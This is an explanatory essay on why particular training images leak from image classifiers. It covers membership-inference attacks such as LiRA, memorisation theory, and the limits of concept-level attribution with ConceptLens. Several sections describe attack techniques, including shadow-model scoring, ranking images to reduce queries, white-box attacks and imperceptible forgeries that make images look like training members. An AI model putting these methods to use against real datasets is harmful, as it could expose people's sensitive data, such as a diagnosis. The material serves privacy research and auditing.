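# Explaining why images leak from vision models: concept-level attribution and its limits

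## What it means for an image to leak, and what a concept can explain

An image classifier is a program that learns to sort pictures into categories from a large set of labelled examples. Someone who can only send it pictures and read its answers can sometimes work out which pictures were in that set. Most training pictures are hard to identify this way, but some are easy. Concept-level attribution is an attempt to explain the difference by naming things in the pictures, such as "airplane" or "wings", rather than pointing at pixels, as other methods do.

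Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each image only 32 by 32 pixels. Its airplane class might include one picture of an airliner from the side against a blue sky, and another of a dark shape on a runway, seen nose-on and cropped so tightly that no wing is visible. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar contrast in real samples of the most and least identifiable training images from each class. The most identifiable images are generally atypical of their class, and sometimes even mislabelled.

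Adding the airliner to a classifier's training set changes very little, because the classifier can learn the same features from thousands of other airplanes. But a classifier that never saw the nose-on picture might give it a 20% probability of being an airplane, while one trained on it might give 97%, because training adjusts the network to fit the labels of its examples. A stranger who gets 97% from a classifier, and knows that classifiers trained without this picture give about 20%, has good reason to think that this one trained on it. For the airliner, the probability is 99% either way, so the stranger can't tell whether it was in the training set.

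A high probability alone does not show that an image has leaked. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and held back another 25,000. They then tried the simple guess that the images the network fit best were the ones it had trained on. Among the best-fitted 1% of images, this guess was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Those images are presumably easy for the network whether or not it has seen them.

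### Leakage, membership and memorisation

Data leakage here means that a trained model reveals information about its training examples. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) separates direct leakage, where an untrusted party accesses the data itself, from indirect leakage, where that party sees only the model and has to infer information about the data. The airplane case is indirect. Such leakage need not involve an attacker. *Survey* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021), a review of leakage from trained models, distinguishes what an ordinary user may come across by accident from what an adversary sets out to extract. Its term for the model under attack is "target model", which below means the classifier whose leakage someone wants to explain.

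Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues define it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to choose between an image from the training set and a fresh one from the same source. The adversary receives the image with its label, may query the model, and must say whether the image was in the training set. To win reliably, the adversary needs the comparison from the airplane example. In the likelihood-ratio attack, now the standard method, the adversary estimates that comparison by training many models of its own.

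If the training set is a medical study of people with one disease, an attacker who wins this game can learn a person's diagnosis, as Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) point out in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Stronger attacks recover part or all of a training example. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage and these attacks as going further. Below, high-risk images are the training images whose membership is easiest to infer, and low-risk images are those whose membership is hardest to infer.

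What makes the inference possible is memorisation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it as a difference between two probabilities. For training example *i*, with picture *x* and label *y*:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the chance that a model *h*, trained by procedure *A* on the full dataset *S*, labels example *i* correctly. The second is the same chance when the dataset lacks example *i*. These are chances because training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. If 95 of 100 models label the nose-on airplane correctly when trained with it, and 20 of 100 do when trained without it, its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The airliner's score is close to zero.

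This formula counts only whether labels are right or wrong. A classifier might label a picture correctly whether or not it was trained on it, but be much more confident if it was. The formula would give zero, even though a careful adversary might notice the difference in confidence. So memorisation here means, slightly more broadly, that a model's behaviour on an example, including its confidence, depends on that example having been in the training set.

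*SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. The usual measure of overfitting is an average over the whole dataset, so it cannot pick out a single image, and memorisation usually begins before overfitting does. A classifier with a respectable test score can therefore still leak a training image such as the nose-on airplane.

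### Two other things called leakage

Machine-learning practitioners also use "data leakage" to mean that test images have slipped into the training set. This makes the test score misleading, but it need not involve anyone's privacy. As Usynin and colleagues note, accurately estimating how a model will perform on unseen data requires a test set distinct from the training data, and a contaminated test set inflates the score because it includes images the model was trained on.

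The other use, concept leakage, is easier to confuse with the present subject because its name includes the word "concept". It occurs in concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on properties that people have named, then predict the answer from those scores. For a bird, such a model might score "black wings" and "medium-sized", then predict the species. Concept leakage occurs when a score carries information beyond its meaning. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes predicted concept values that encode more than the probability that the concept is present. For instance, the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 for "black wings" might carry information about the species that has nothing to do with wings.

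*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes a score that carries information about another concept from one that carries information about the final answer, and argues that some of this leakage is benign. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model that must recognise reptiles without a score for "scales" will do badly unless that information gets through some other way. This kind of leakage concerns what a model's internal scores mean. A bottleneck model could have plenty of it without exposing any training images, and an ordinary classifier with no concept scores can expose many.

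### Pixels, concepts and other images

Suppose an auditor has found that the image of the nose-on airplane leaks and wants to know why. One kind of explanation is a heat map, which marks the regions of the image that mattered most to a chosen output of a model. Grad-CAM, a common technique, computes one by weighting the model's internal activations, or its attention, by how strongly that output responds to them. The result might be a bright patch over the lower half of the fuselage. The auditor then has to decide whether the patch reflects a shape, a shadow, the runway underneath or something else.

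A concept is a property that a person can name, such as an object, a part, a texture or a setting. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "an abstract and semantic representation of a characteristic or feature", and gives the example of a kitten with brown eyes, pointed ears and white fur. An explanation in concepts would be that the airplane images that leak tend to lack visible wings. The auditor can check that by eye and compare it across hundreds of pictures, which is hard to do with bright patches. But somebody has to choose the words, so if the trait that matters has no name, or nobody thought of it, it won't appear in the explanation.

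An auditor can also explain the leak by pointing to other training images. Feldman and Zhang estimate how much each training picture changes a model's accuracy on each test picture, using the same subtraction as for memorisation. In ImageNet, a much larger collection, they found 1,641 strongly linked pairs. Most of the test pictures in these pairs depended strongly on just one training picture, and in most pairs the two images clearly look alike. Applied to a leak, this analysis yields neighbours, which are the pictures whose presence or absence makes the nose-on airplane easier or harder to identify.

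(Explanations can themselves be a source of leakage. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes attacks that infer membership from the explanations a system publishes with its predictions.)

To score how well the concept "wings" fits each of thousands of pictures, researchers use an image-text model, a network trained on pictures with their captions. It learns which caption goes with which picture, and in some designs it also learns to fill in a hidden word using the picture and the rest of the sentence. When a model with this second ability is given the nose-on airplane and a sentence about an airplane with one word missing, the probability it assigns to "wings" is a rough measure of how well the concept fits.

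Attention controls how much these models use each part of their input. The model divides the picture into small square patches and the sentence into words. When it processes the word "wings", it gives every patch a weight and blends the patches in those proportions to compute its result for that word. Laid over the picture, the weights form a cross-attention map ("cross" because it links words to image regions), which appears to show where the wings are.

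Such a map may not explain why an image leaks, for two reasons. First, Espinosa Zarlenga cites strong evidence that attention weights do not, in general, faithfully reflect the decision process of the model that produces them. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the explained model computes. Second, the image-text model is usually a proxy for the model that leaks. A proxy model is a separate network with its own training data, and it scores the concepts in a picture without access to the classifier.

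### Three questions about one leak

"Why did this image leak?" runs together three questions:

1. What sets the image apart from images that do not leak?
2. What did the target model store about it?
3. What would have prevented the storing?

Concept scores from a proxy model are direct evidence about what sets an image apart. A difference in the "wings" score between high-risk and low-risk airplane images is a finding about the images, and possibly a useful one. Chang and colleagues report such a difference using their method, ConceptLens, and also suggest that "wings" may be a reinforcing factor in the classifier's memory. The images alone cannot settle that second claim, because it is about what the classifier has stored.

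If a photograph of a truck is mislabelled "airplane", a proxy model will correctly score it as a poor match for "airplane" and "wings". But the classifier only has to recognise this one photograph well enough to give it the wrong label. It might do that by the truck's shape, a patch of orange in one corner, or a texture with no name. The absence of wings is equally consistent with all of these, so it doesn't show which one the classifier used. Not every unusual image is memorised, either. Usynin and colleagues observe that difficult examples may depend heavily on their own presence in the training set, as mislabelled ones do, but that poorly acquired images can be difficult without this dependence.

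Researchers have to examine a model to learn what it stored, because the images alone can't show where memorisation happens. Feldman and Zhang did this indirectly. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred classes, then kept everything but the last layer fixed and retrained that layer with and without particular images. This test no longer identified the memorised images, because the fixed layers had already learned from every image and leaving one out of the retraining made little difference. Feldman and Zhang concluded that most memorisation happens in the layers before the last one. Usynin and colleagues report that studies disagree, with some placing memorisation in the last layers and others in individual neurons scattered over many layers.

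The onion experiments by Carlini and colleagues show more strikingly that describing which images leak is different from preventing the leak. They found the 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images that were easiest to identify as members. When the attack was set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 non-members, it caught 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of those outside the riskiest 5,000. Deleting the 5,000 and retraining lowered the rate to 0.6%, rather than the expected 0.1% or so, because images that had been safe were now exposed. Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as strong as before, so the smaller dataset does not explain the new exposure.

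The same thing happens with a single image. The researchers removed ten carefully chosen training pictures, which raised the accuracy of membership guesses about one target image from 66% to 81%. The target itself, including every concept in it, had not changed.

Whether an image is odd seems to depend on the other images in the training set, so the removals did change what sets the target apart. Carlini and colleagues describe the effect in much the same way, as inliers turning into outliers. A good explanation therefore has to mention the target's neighbours, which a list of the concepts present in the picture does not do.

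A duplicate can make an image leak less, even though the image itself is just as unusual as before. If the training set contains a second copy of the nose-on airplane, it is hard to tell whether the first was there too, because the second has the same effect on the classifier. For five CIFAR-10 images that had near-copies in the training set, removing one or two of the copies raised the attack's advantage over random guessing by 42 percentage points on average. Deliberately duplicating an image doesn't protect it, though, because if both copies enter or leave the training set together, the adversary has to tell zero copies from two, which is easier than telling zero from one.

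Leakage also depends on the training procedure, which no description of the images can capture. Jebreel and Sánchez kept the same datasets but trained the models with stronger measures against overfitting and, in some tests, started from a network already trained on other images. The attack became much weaker, and the models became more accurate. The same odd airplane image can therefore leak under one training procedure but not another.

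Prevention may also reduce a model's accuracy, depending on how useful the odd images were. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more in Feldman and Zhang's estimates. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for removing a random set of the same size. The theory that Feldman and Zhang set out to test predicts this. In that theory, rare kinds of picture make up a good part of the world, a model has to memorise the few examples it gets of each, and useful rare images can be statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones at training time.

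## Measuring which training images leak

To explain why some images leak, we first need to know which ones do. Carlini and colleagues turned the comparison from the airplane example into a test for this, called the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA).

### The likelihood-ratio attack, step by step

The adversary first trains shadow models, which are classifiers of the same type as the target, on data the adversary controls. Each shadow model trains on a different half of a pool of images, chosen so that every image is in the training set of exactly half the models. With 256 shadow models, each image has 128 models that trained on it and 128 that did not. The adversary uses the same 256 models for every image in the pool.

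Each shadow model then gives a probability *p* for the picture's true class. Probabilities are hard to compare near the top of the scale, where 99% and 99.9% look almost the same even though 99.9% leaves a tenth as much doubt. LiRA therefore converts them:

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9. On this scale the scores for one picture roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, which takes only a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*² to describe. The adversary fits one Gaussian to the scores from models that trained on the picture ("in") and another to the scores from models that did not ("out"). Then the adversary sends the picture to the target model, converts the answer to a score *s*, and divides the height of the "in" curve at *s* by the height of the "out" curve:

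$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A large ratio points to membership.

This example uses two hypothetical photographs of ships, one taken from directly overhead and one from the side, and assumes that the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 in every group.

| | Overhead ship | Side-view ship |
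|---|---|---|
| Mean score, models trained on it | 6.0 (99.8%) | 7.0 (99.9%) |
| Mean score, models not trained on it | 1.0 (73%) | 6.7 (99.9%) |
| KL divergence between the two groups | 5.6 | 0.02 |
| Chance of catching it as a member, at 1 false alarm per 1,000 | 60% | 0.2% |

At these mean scores a classifier labels both ships correctly, whether or not it trained on them. The overhead ship is exposed because its two bell curves are far apart relative to their width. The KL divergence measures this separation. It is the average of log Λ over models that trained on the picture. For two Gaussians of equal width, it equals (μ_in − μ_out)²/(2σ²), which is 25/4.5 ≈ 5.6 for the overhead ship and 0.09/4.5 = 0.02 for the side view.

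If the target model's score for the overhead ship is 6, that score is about 260 times as likely to come from a model that trained on the picture as from one that didn't. For the side-view ship, a score of 7 gives a ratio of 1.02, and even an unusually high score of 10 raises it only to about 1.5. An adversary who looked only at confidence would pick the wrong ship, because classifiers are more confident about the side view.

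Most of LiRA's strength comes from judging each image against its own pair of curves. Carlini and colleagues started by guessing that images the model fits well are members, which caught none of CIFAR-10's members at one false alarm per thousand non-members. Giving each image its own threshold raised the share of members caught to 1.7%. Converting the scores and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%, and also querying flipped and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

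One version of the attack takes less computation, for an adversary who can't train new models for every new picture. It uses only shadow models that did not train on the picture, and measures how unlikely the target's confidence would be if the target hadn't trained on it either. At the same false-alarm rate, it catches at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

### Why average accuracy misleads

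Earlier studies mostly scored an attack by its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, which can hide how well it identifies members with few false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the simple guess is right 59.4% of the time and LiRA 63.8%, so the two look similar by this measure. An older attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers is right 53.5% of the time, but it identifies 2.2% of members at one false alarm per thousand non-members, while the simple guess identifies none.

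Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to illustrate the problem. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but Attack B is useless, while Attack A seriously violates the privacy of the people it identifies.

The better measure is an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members (images in the training set) that the attack catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. The false-positive rate has to be low because members are often scarce. Suppose an adversary checks a million photographs, of which a thousand were in the training set. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack would wrongly flag almost 100,000 photographs. Even if it caught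 all thousand members, they would make up only about 1% of the photographs it flagged.

The same reasoning applies to explaining leakage. Most images hardly leak, so an average over the whole dataset mainly describes images with little leakage to explain.

### Memorisation and the long tail

The memorisation score from the airplane example is the chance that a model labels an image correctly when that image is in its training set, minus the chance when it isn't. Measuring this directly, by leaving out one image at a time, would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100 and, for each image, compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. By this estimate, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25.

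LiRA sorts its shadow models in the same way, so a single set of models can supply both measures. The memorisation score ignores confidence. It equals the advantage of a very crude attack that guesses "member" whenever the classifier gets the label right, because the attack's true-positive rate is the first probability in the subtraction and its false-positive rate is the second. A highly memorised image must therefore leak, but an image can also leak with a low memorisation score. LiRA easily detects the overhead ship, for example, even though its score can't exceed about 0.25, because only about a quarter of the models that never trained on it give its true class less than 50%.

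Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier may have to memorise some training images to do well on new ones. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Images of birds, for example, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail of them are rare, so a dataset will contain exactly one image from many of them. Feldman assumes that a classifier often can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on at least one example from it.

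Now consider a picture that is the only one of its kind in the dataset. If its kind makes up about 1/*n* of the world's pictures, memorising the label will probably help with others like it later. If its kind is far rarer than that, memorising it brings almost nothing. But a single example looks the same either way, so a training procedure that ignores lone pictures, in order to avoid the freaks, ignores the useful ones too. Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

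$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} \;+\; \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of lone examples the model gets wrong}]$$

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in *n* draws. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 images, about 17% of the images are alone in their subpopulation. Failing to fit them raises the error by about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of around 15%.

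The argument extends to some mislabelled pictures. If a picture is the only one of its kind, its label is the best available guess, even if it is wrong. But when many similar pictures show what the right label is, memorising a wrong one can do harm.

There is good evidence that memorisation improves test accuracy on at least some datasets. Feldman and Zhang removed the memorised CIFAR-100 images that strongly affected a particular test image. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the loss came from the affected test images. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images on CIFAR-100, but only 35 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory's settings carry over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can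 Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorisation can also help a model combine rare features.

Feldman notes in passing that the subpopulations in his theory need not match any category that people can define, because they depend on the representation the learning algorithm uses, which is often fairly low-level. This is awkward for concept-level attribution, since a picture might leak because it is the only one of a kind that people have no name for.

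Carlini and colleagues looked for a cause more directly by adding 1,000 atypical examples at a time to CIFAR-10 and measuring the gap between the two bell curves for each. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images had gaps close to zero. Pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet had somewhat larger gaps, and CIFAR-100 pictures with random CIFAR-10 labels had larger gaps still. CIFAR-10 test pictures with random labels had the largest. The content of those test pictures was ordinary, so a list of the concepts in them could not have identified them unless somebody also compared the list with the labels.

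### Cheaper ways to find the exposed images

Training hundreds of shadow models is out of the question for a large network. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate each image's risk from a single trained model. They start with linear regression, where they can calculate exactly how much a model's squared error on one example grows, on average, when that example is left out of training. For *n* examples with *p* features each, the leading term is:

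$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \ell_i] \approx \frac{2\,\varepsilon_i^2\,\bar{h}_i}{n-p}$$

The leverage *h̄* measures how far the example's features are from the centre of the data, relative to the data's spread. The error *ε* measures how far its label is from the true relationship's prediction. Because the formula multiplies the two, an example with unusual features leaks little if its label was predictable.

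The last layer of a deep network is usually linear, even though the whole network is not, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply a version of the formula to the features that reach that layer. To test it, they ranked images with LiRA, using 200 shadow models, and checked how many of the riskiest 1% appeared in the top 5% of their own ranking. A random ranking would be expected to find 5% of them. On CIFAR-10, their ranking found 62.8%, while a ranking by training loss, which measures how badly the model fits each image, found 53.7%. The figures were 36.8% and 23.5% on CIFAR-100, and 90.4% and 74.3% on a set of blood-cell images, where they used a pre-trained network with fixed features. Scoring the images was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models.

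That is good enough to find images that may leak, but it's a weak basis for explaining why they do. Their CIFAR-10 models had 25,000 training images, so the top 5% is 1,250 images, and only about 157 of those, or one in eight, are among LiRA's riskiest 250.

Some of the misses may come from relying on the last layer. In Feldman and Zhang's last-layer test, only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, apparently because the earlier layers had already moved memorised images close to others of their class. Such an image could look ordinary by the time it reaches the last layer. Dorseuil and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not account for what happens in earlier layers.

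Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential*, rank images before sending any to a commercial model, because every query costs money and is logged. An image's rank depends on its average loss in reference models that did not train on it, minus its average loss in those that did. The method still requires reference models, 128 pairs by default, although a single pair gave a nearly comparable result.

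The savings in queries are large. To find 1,000 CIFAR-10 members at one false alarm per thousand, LiRA needed 20,976 queries in random order and 2,140 in ranked order. (Zhao and colleagues used their knowledge of the true members to balance the test groups, so a real adversary should expect somewhat different numbers.)

Their rankings also show that some images leak far more than others. AUC, a common measure of an attack, is the chance that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing would get 50%. LiRA's AUC was 74% over all the CIFAR-10 images, 98% for the top fifth of the ranking and 51% for the bottom fifth. With a target model trained to overfit less, the overall AUC dropped to 58%, but it was still 81% for the 5,000 highest-ranked images.

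### How stable the risk labels are

A "high-risk" image is one on which the attack tends to succeed across many training runs. In a single run the attack either succeeds or fails, so Dorseuil and colleagues regard an image's risk in one particular trained model as ill-defined. In the invented example, LiRA misses the overhead ship in 40% of the models trained on it, purely because of chance in the training.

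Using enough models averages out the variation between runs. In the onion experiments, Carlini and colleagues scored every CIFAR-10 image twice, with a separate set of 100,000 models each time. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998 and shared 4,974 of the 5,000 riskiest images. Few auditors can train 100,000 models. Zhao and colleagues ranked the images four times, using 32 pairs of models each time, and 88.2% of a 20,000-image low-risk list was the same in all four runs. That agreement is good, but more than 2,000 places on each list still depended on the run.

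Using more models does not help if the training data change. The onion experiments showed that deleting exposed images can expose others, and Carlini and colleagues mention a similar effect when an adversary adds data. They recommend repeating an audit whenever the dataset changes, and warn that even after a repeat audit, a low score can give a false sense of security.

The choice of network architecture seems to change the ranking of images only modestly. Feldman and Zhang found that architectures with similar accuracy memorised largely the same CIFAR-100 images. Zhao and colleagues attacked a VGG16 network using rankings from ResNet-18. On the top fifth of CIFAR-10 images, the attack's AUC was 94.9%, compared with 96.3% when the ranking came from VGG16 itself. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 94.4% to 90.5%.

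The overall amount of leakage is much less predictable than the order. In the original LiRA experiments, Carlini and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 models with the same gap between training and test accuracy could differ 100-fold in vulnerability. Larger models leaked more. The attack weakened more when the attacker wrongly guessed the target's data augmentation (the random flips and shifts applied to images during training) than when they wrongly guessed its architecture or optimiser.

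Whether an image is low-risk also depends on the attacker's access. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski et al., 2026) assumes an attacker with full access to the network's internals. For each candidate image, the attack adjusts random noise until it produces internal activations similar to the candidate's, then runs an existing membership test on the result. This raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62, hardly better than guessing, to 0.81–0.88. An image that seems safe from an attacker who sees only the model's outputs may not be safe from the model's developer or anyone who downloads the weights.

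### Images altered to look like members

The pictures discussed so far were unaltered. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, show that someone can alter a picture the model never trained on so that a membership inference attack classifies it as a training image. They adjust the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence in the true class, while limiting how far each colour value can change. In their ImageNet examples the limit is 2 out of 255, a change too small for a person to see.

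The trick works on LiRA because higher confidence moves the score toward the "in" curve. If the overhead ship were not in the training set, its score would typically be around 1, and a forger would only have to raise it to about 6. Other attacks also use high confidence as a sign of membership, so the same forgery can work on several of them.

Gao and colleagues found a way to detect many of these forgeries. As the model's confidence in the altered picture rises, its loss becomes less sensitive to small pixel changes, and generally ends up less sensitive than it is for real members, even those with the same confidence. Comparing the network's internal features doesn't help much, because the features of forgeries and real members overlap almost completely in the late layers.

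Forgeries pose little risk to a developer auditing its own training set, since it knows which pictures it used. The risk is greater when someone else supplies the pictures, such as a photographer who claims that a company trained on her work. A concept-level explanation would not protect against this. The attack flags only the forgery, even though the original shows the same ship with the same visible parts.

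Even without forgery, errors in the risk labels affect any comparison of concepts, such as Chang and colleagues' comparison of 200 high-risk and 200 low-risk CIFAR-10 images. Suppose wings are visible in 40% of the airplane images that leak and 50% of those that don't. If a fifth of each labeled group belongs in the other, the measured rates become 42% and 48%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 6.

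Random mistakes like these make a real difference harder to find, while systematic mistakes can produce a difference unrelated to leakage. An auditor who ranks images by training loss to save time will collect pictures that are hard to classify, only some of which leak. If airplanes that are hard to classify tend to lack visible wings, missing wings will seem to explain the leak whether or not they do.

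## How ConceptLens turns an image into concept measurements

ConceptLens takes all its measurements from ALBEF, a proxy model that Li, Selvaraju and colleagues trained to relate images to text (*Align before Fuse*, 2021). Chang and colleagues use the leaking classifier only beforehand, when they run LiRA with 64 shadow models to choose the high-risk and low-risk images. If two classifiers are trained on the same image and only one leaks it, ConceptLens gives the image the same measurements for both.

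The user supplies a picture and a text that names some concepts. For the nose-on airplane on the runway, the text could be an example from Chang and colleagues: "an image of an airplane with its wings and body in the sky". The text describes a typical airplane, so it doesn't have to match this picture, which shows no wings and was taken on the ground. The measurements show how far a given picture departs from that description. Chang and colleagues call a difference in these measurements between the examined images and normal ones a concept shift.

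### The proxy model

ALBEF has three parts. Its image encoder is a 12-layer ViT-B/16, a network that cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A 6-layer text encoder computes a vector for each word. A 6-layer fusion encoder then updates the word vectors using the patch vectors, so that the vector for "wings" depends on the picture.

Li and colleagues trained ALBEF on 14.1 million captioned images, mostly from the web, at 256 by 256 pixels, which gives 256 patches per image. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to this size also has 256 patches, but each covers only four of the original pixels.

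The image and text encoders also produce one summary vector each, *v* for the whole picture and *w* for the whole text. Two learned transformations, *g_v* and *g_w*, reduce these to 256 numbers and scale them to length 1. The dot product of the results is the similarity between picture *I* and text *T*:

$$s(I,T) = g_v(v)^\top g_w(w)$$

The contrastive objective trains this similarity. ALBEF compares a picture with its own caption and with thousands of captions from other pictures, then converts the similarities into probabilities:

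$$p_m(I) = \frac{\exp(s(I,T_m)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s(I,T_k)/\tau)}$$

Here *p_m* is the probability that caption *T_m* belongs to the picture. The temperature τ, which the model also learns, controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. If τ were 0.1, a caption with a similarity of 0.5 would get about seven times the probability of one with 0.3. ALBEF makes the same calculation in the other direction, from a text to candidate pictures, and training minimises the average of the two errors:

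$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(y^{\text{i2t}}, p^{\text{i2t}}) + H(y^{\text{t2i}}, p^{\text{t2i}})\right]$$

The labels *y* mark the correct partner, and *H* is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct partner. A correct caption with a probability of 50% contributes an error of 0.69, and one with 99% contributes 0.01.

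The masked-word objective trains the fusion encoder. Li and colleagues hide 15% of the words in a caption at random, and the model has to predict them from the picture and the remaining text, written *T̂*. The probability of a word *y* at a hidden position is:

$$p^{\text{msk}}(y \mid I,\hat{T}) = \frac{\exp(\psi(y)^\top f(I,\hat{T}))}{\sum_{u}\exp(\psi(u)^\top f(I,\hat{T}))}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p^{\text{msk}}(y^{*} \mid I,\hat{T})\right]$$

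The vector *f* is the fusion encoder's output for the hidden position, ψ(*y*) is a learned vector for the word *y*, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The error is small when the true word *y*\* gets a high probability. Another objective trains the fusion encoder to produce a matching score, which estimates whether a picture and a text belong together.

### From one picture to three measurements

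The simplest measurement is similarity, the dot product *s* between the summary vectors of the nose-on airplane image and the full sentence. A score of 0.34 would mean little by itself, because contrastive training only teaches the model to score the right caption higher than the wrong ones. If other airplane pictures averaged 0.40 with the same sentence, the score would show that this image fits the sentence worse than they do. Even then, an auditor couldn't tell from *s* which part of the sentence fits badly. The two encoders work separately and the comparison uses only their summary vectors, so missing wings, a missing sky and a blurry fuselage can all lower *s*.

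To measure "wings" on its own, ConceptLens hides that word and records the probability ALBEF assigns to it, given the picture and the rest of the sentence. Chang and colleagues call this probability the concept prediction posterior. ConceptLens measures "airplane", "body" and "sky" the same way, hiding one word at a time.

The posterior for a hidden word depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the picture, so a posterior of 0.45 for "wings" does not mean a 45% chance that wings are visible. The sentence mentions an airplane and hides the word between "its" and "and body in the sky", so "wings" would be a good guess without the picture. When the hidden word is "airplane", the "an" before it nearly rules out "bird" and "plane". Every airplane picture gets the same sentence, so a difference in the posterior between two pictures must come from the pictures. But if the text makes one word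 nearly certain, the picture can change the posterior only slightly.

The posterior also depends on which other words would fit. Web captions are often incomplete, so Li and colleagues did not want to penalise ALBEF for predicting a reasonable word that was not in the caption. They trained it partly to match the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself, which spread probability over several plausible words. "Wings" might therefore score low because the wings are missing, or because "tail" and "engines" fit as well.

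**Attention map.** The last measurement adds location. In each layer of the fusion encoder, the vector for word *i* produces a query *q_i*, and the vector for patch *j* produces a key *k_j* and a value *u_j*. The match between query and key determines how much of that patch's value goes into the word's new vector *o_i*:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,u_j$$

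Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a query, keeps the scores in a workable range. Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel, and each "head" uses a different set of learned transformations. The weights *A_ij* in a word's cross-attention map always add up to 1, even if the picture contains nothing the word describes.

A large weight shows that information flowed from a patch to a word, but it may have had little effect on the output. Grad-CAM addresses this by taking account of the gradient, which measures how much an output would change if an internal value changed slightly. The original method, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), was for convolutional networks, which compute a stack of feature maps *F^k* from a picture. It weights each map by its average gradient and adds them up:

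$$L^c = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\right), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

Here *y^c* is the output to explain, such as the score for "dog", and *Z* is the number of positions in a map. For attention, a review of such methods, *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), describes a version that multiplies each weight by its own gradient, sets negative results to zero, and averages over the *n* heads:

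$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\ A^{h}_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{h}_{ij}}\right)$$

Suppose in one head, "wings" gives a weight of 0.30 to a patch of tarmac and 0.10 to a patch at the edge of the fuselage. The cross-attention map is brightest on the tarmac. If the gradient is −0.5 for the tarmac and 2 for the fuselage, Grad-CAM gives them 0 and 0.2, so its map is brightest at the edge of the fuselage.

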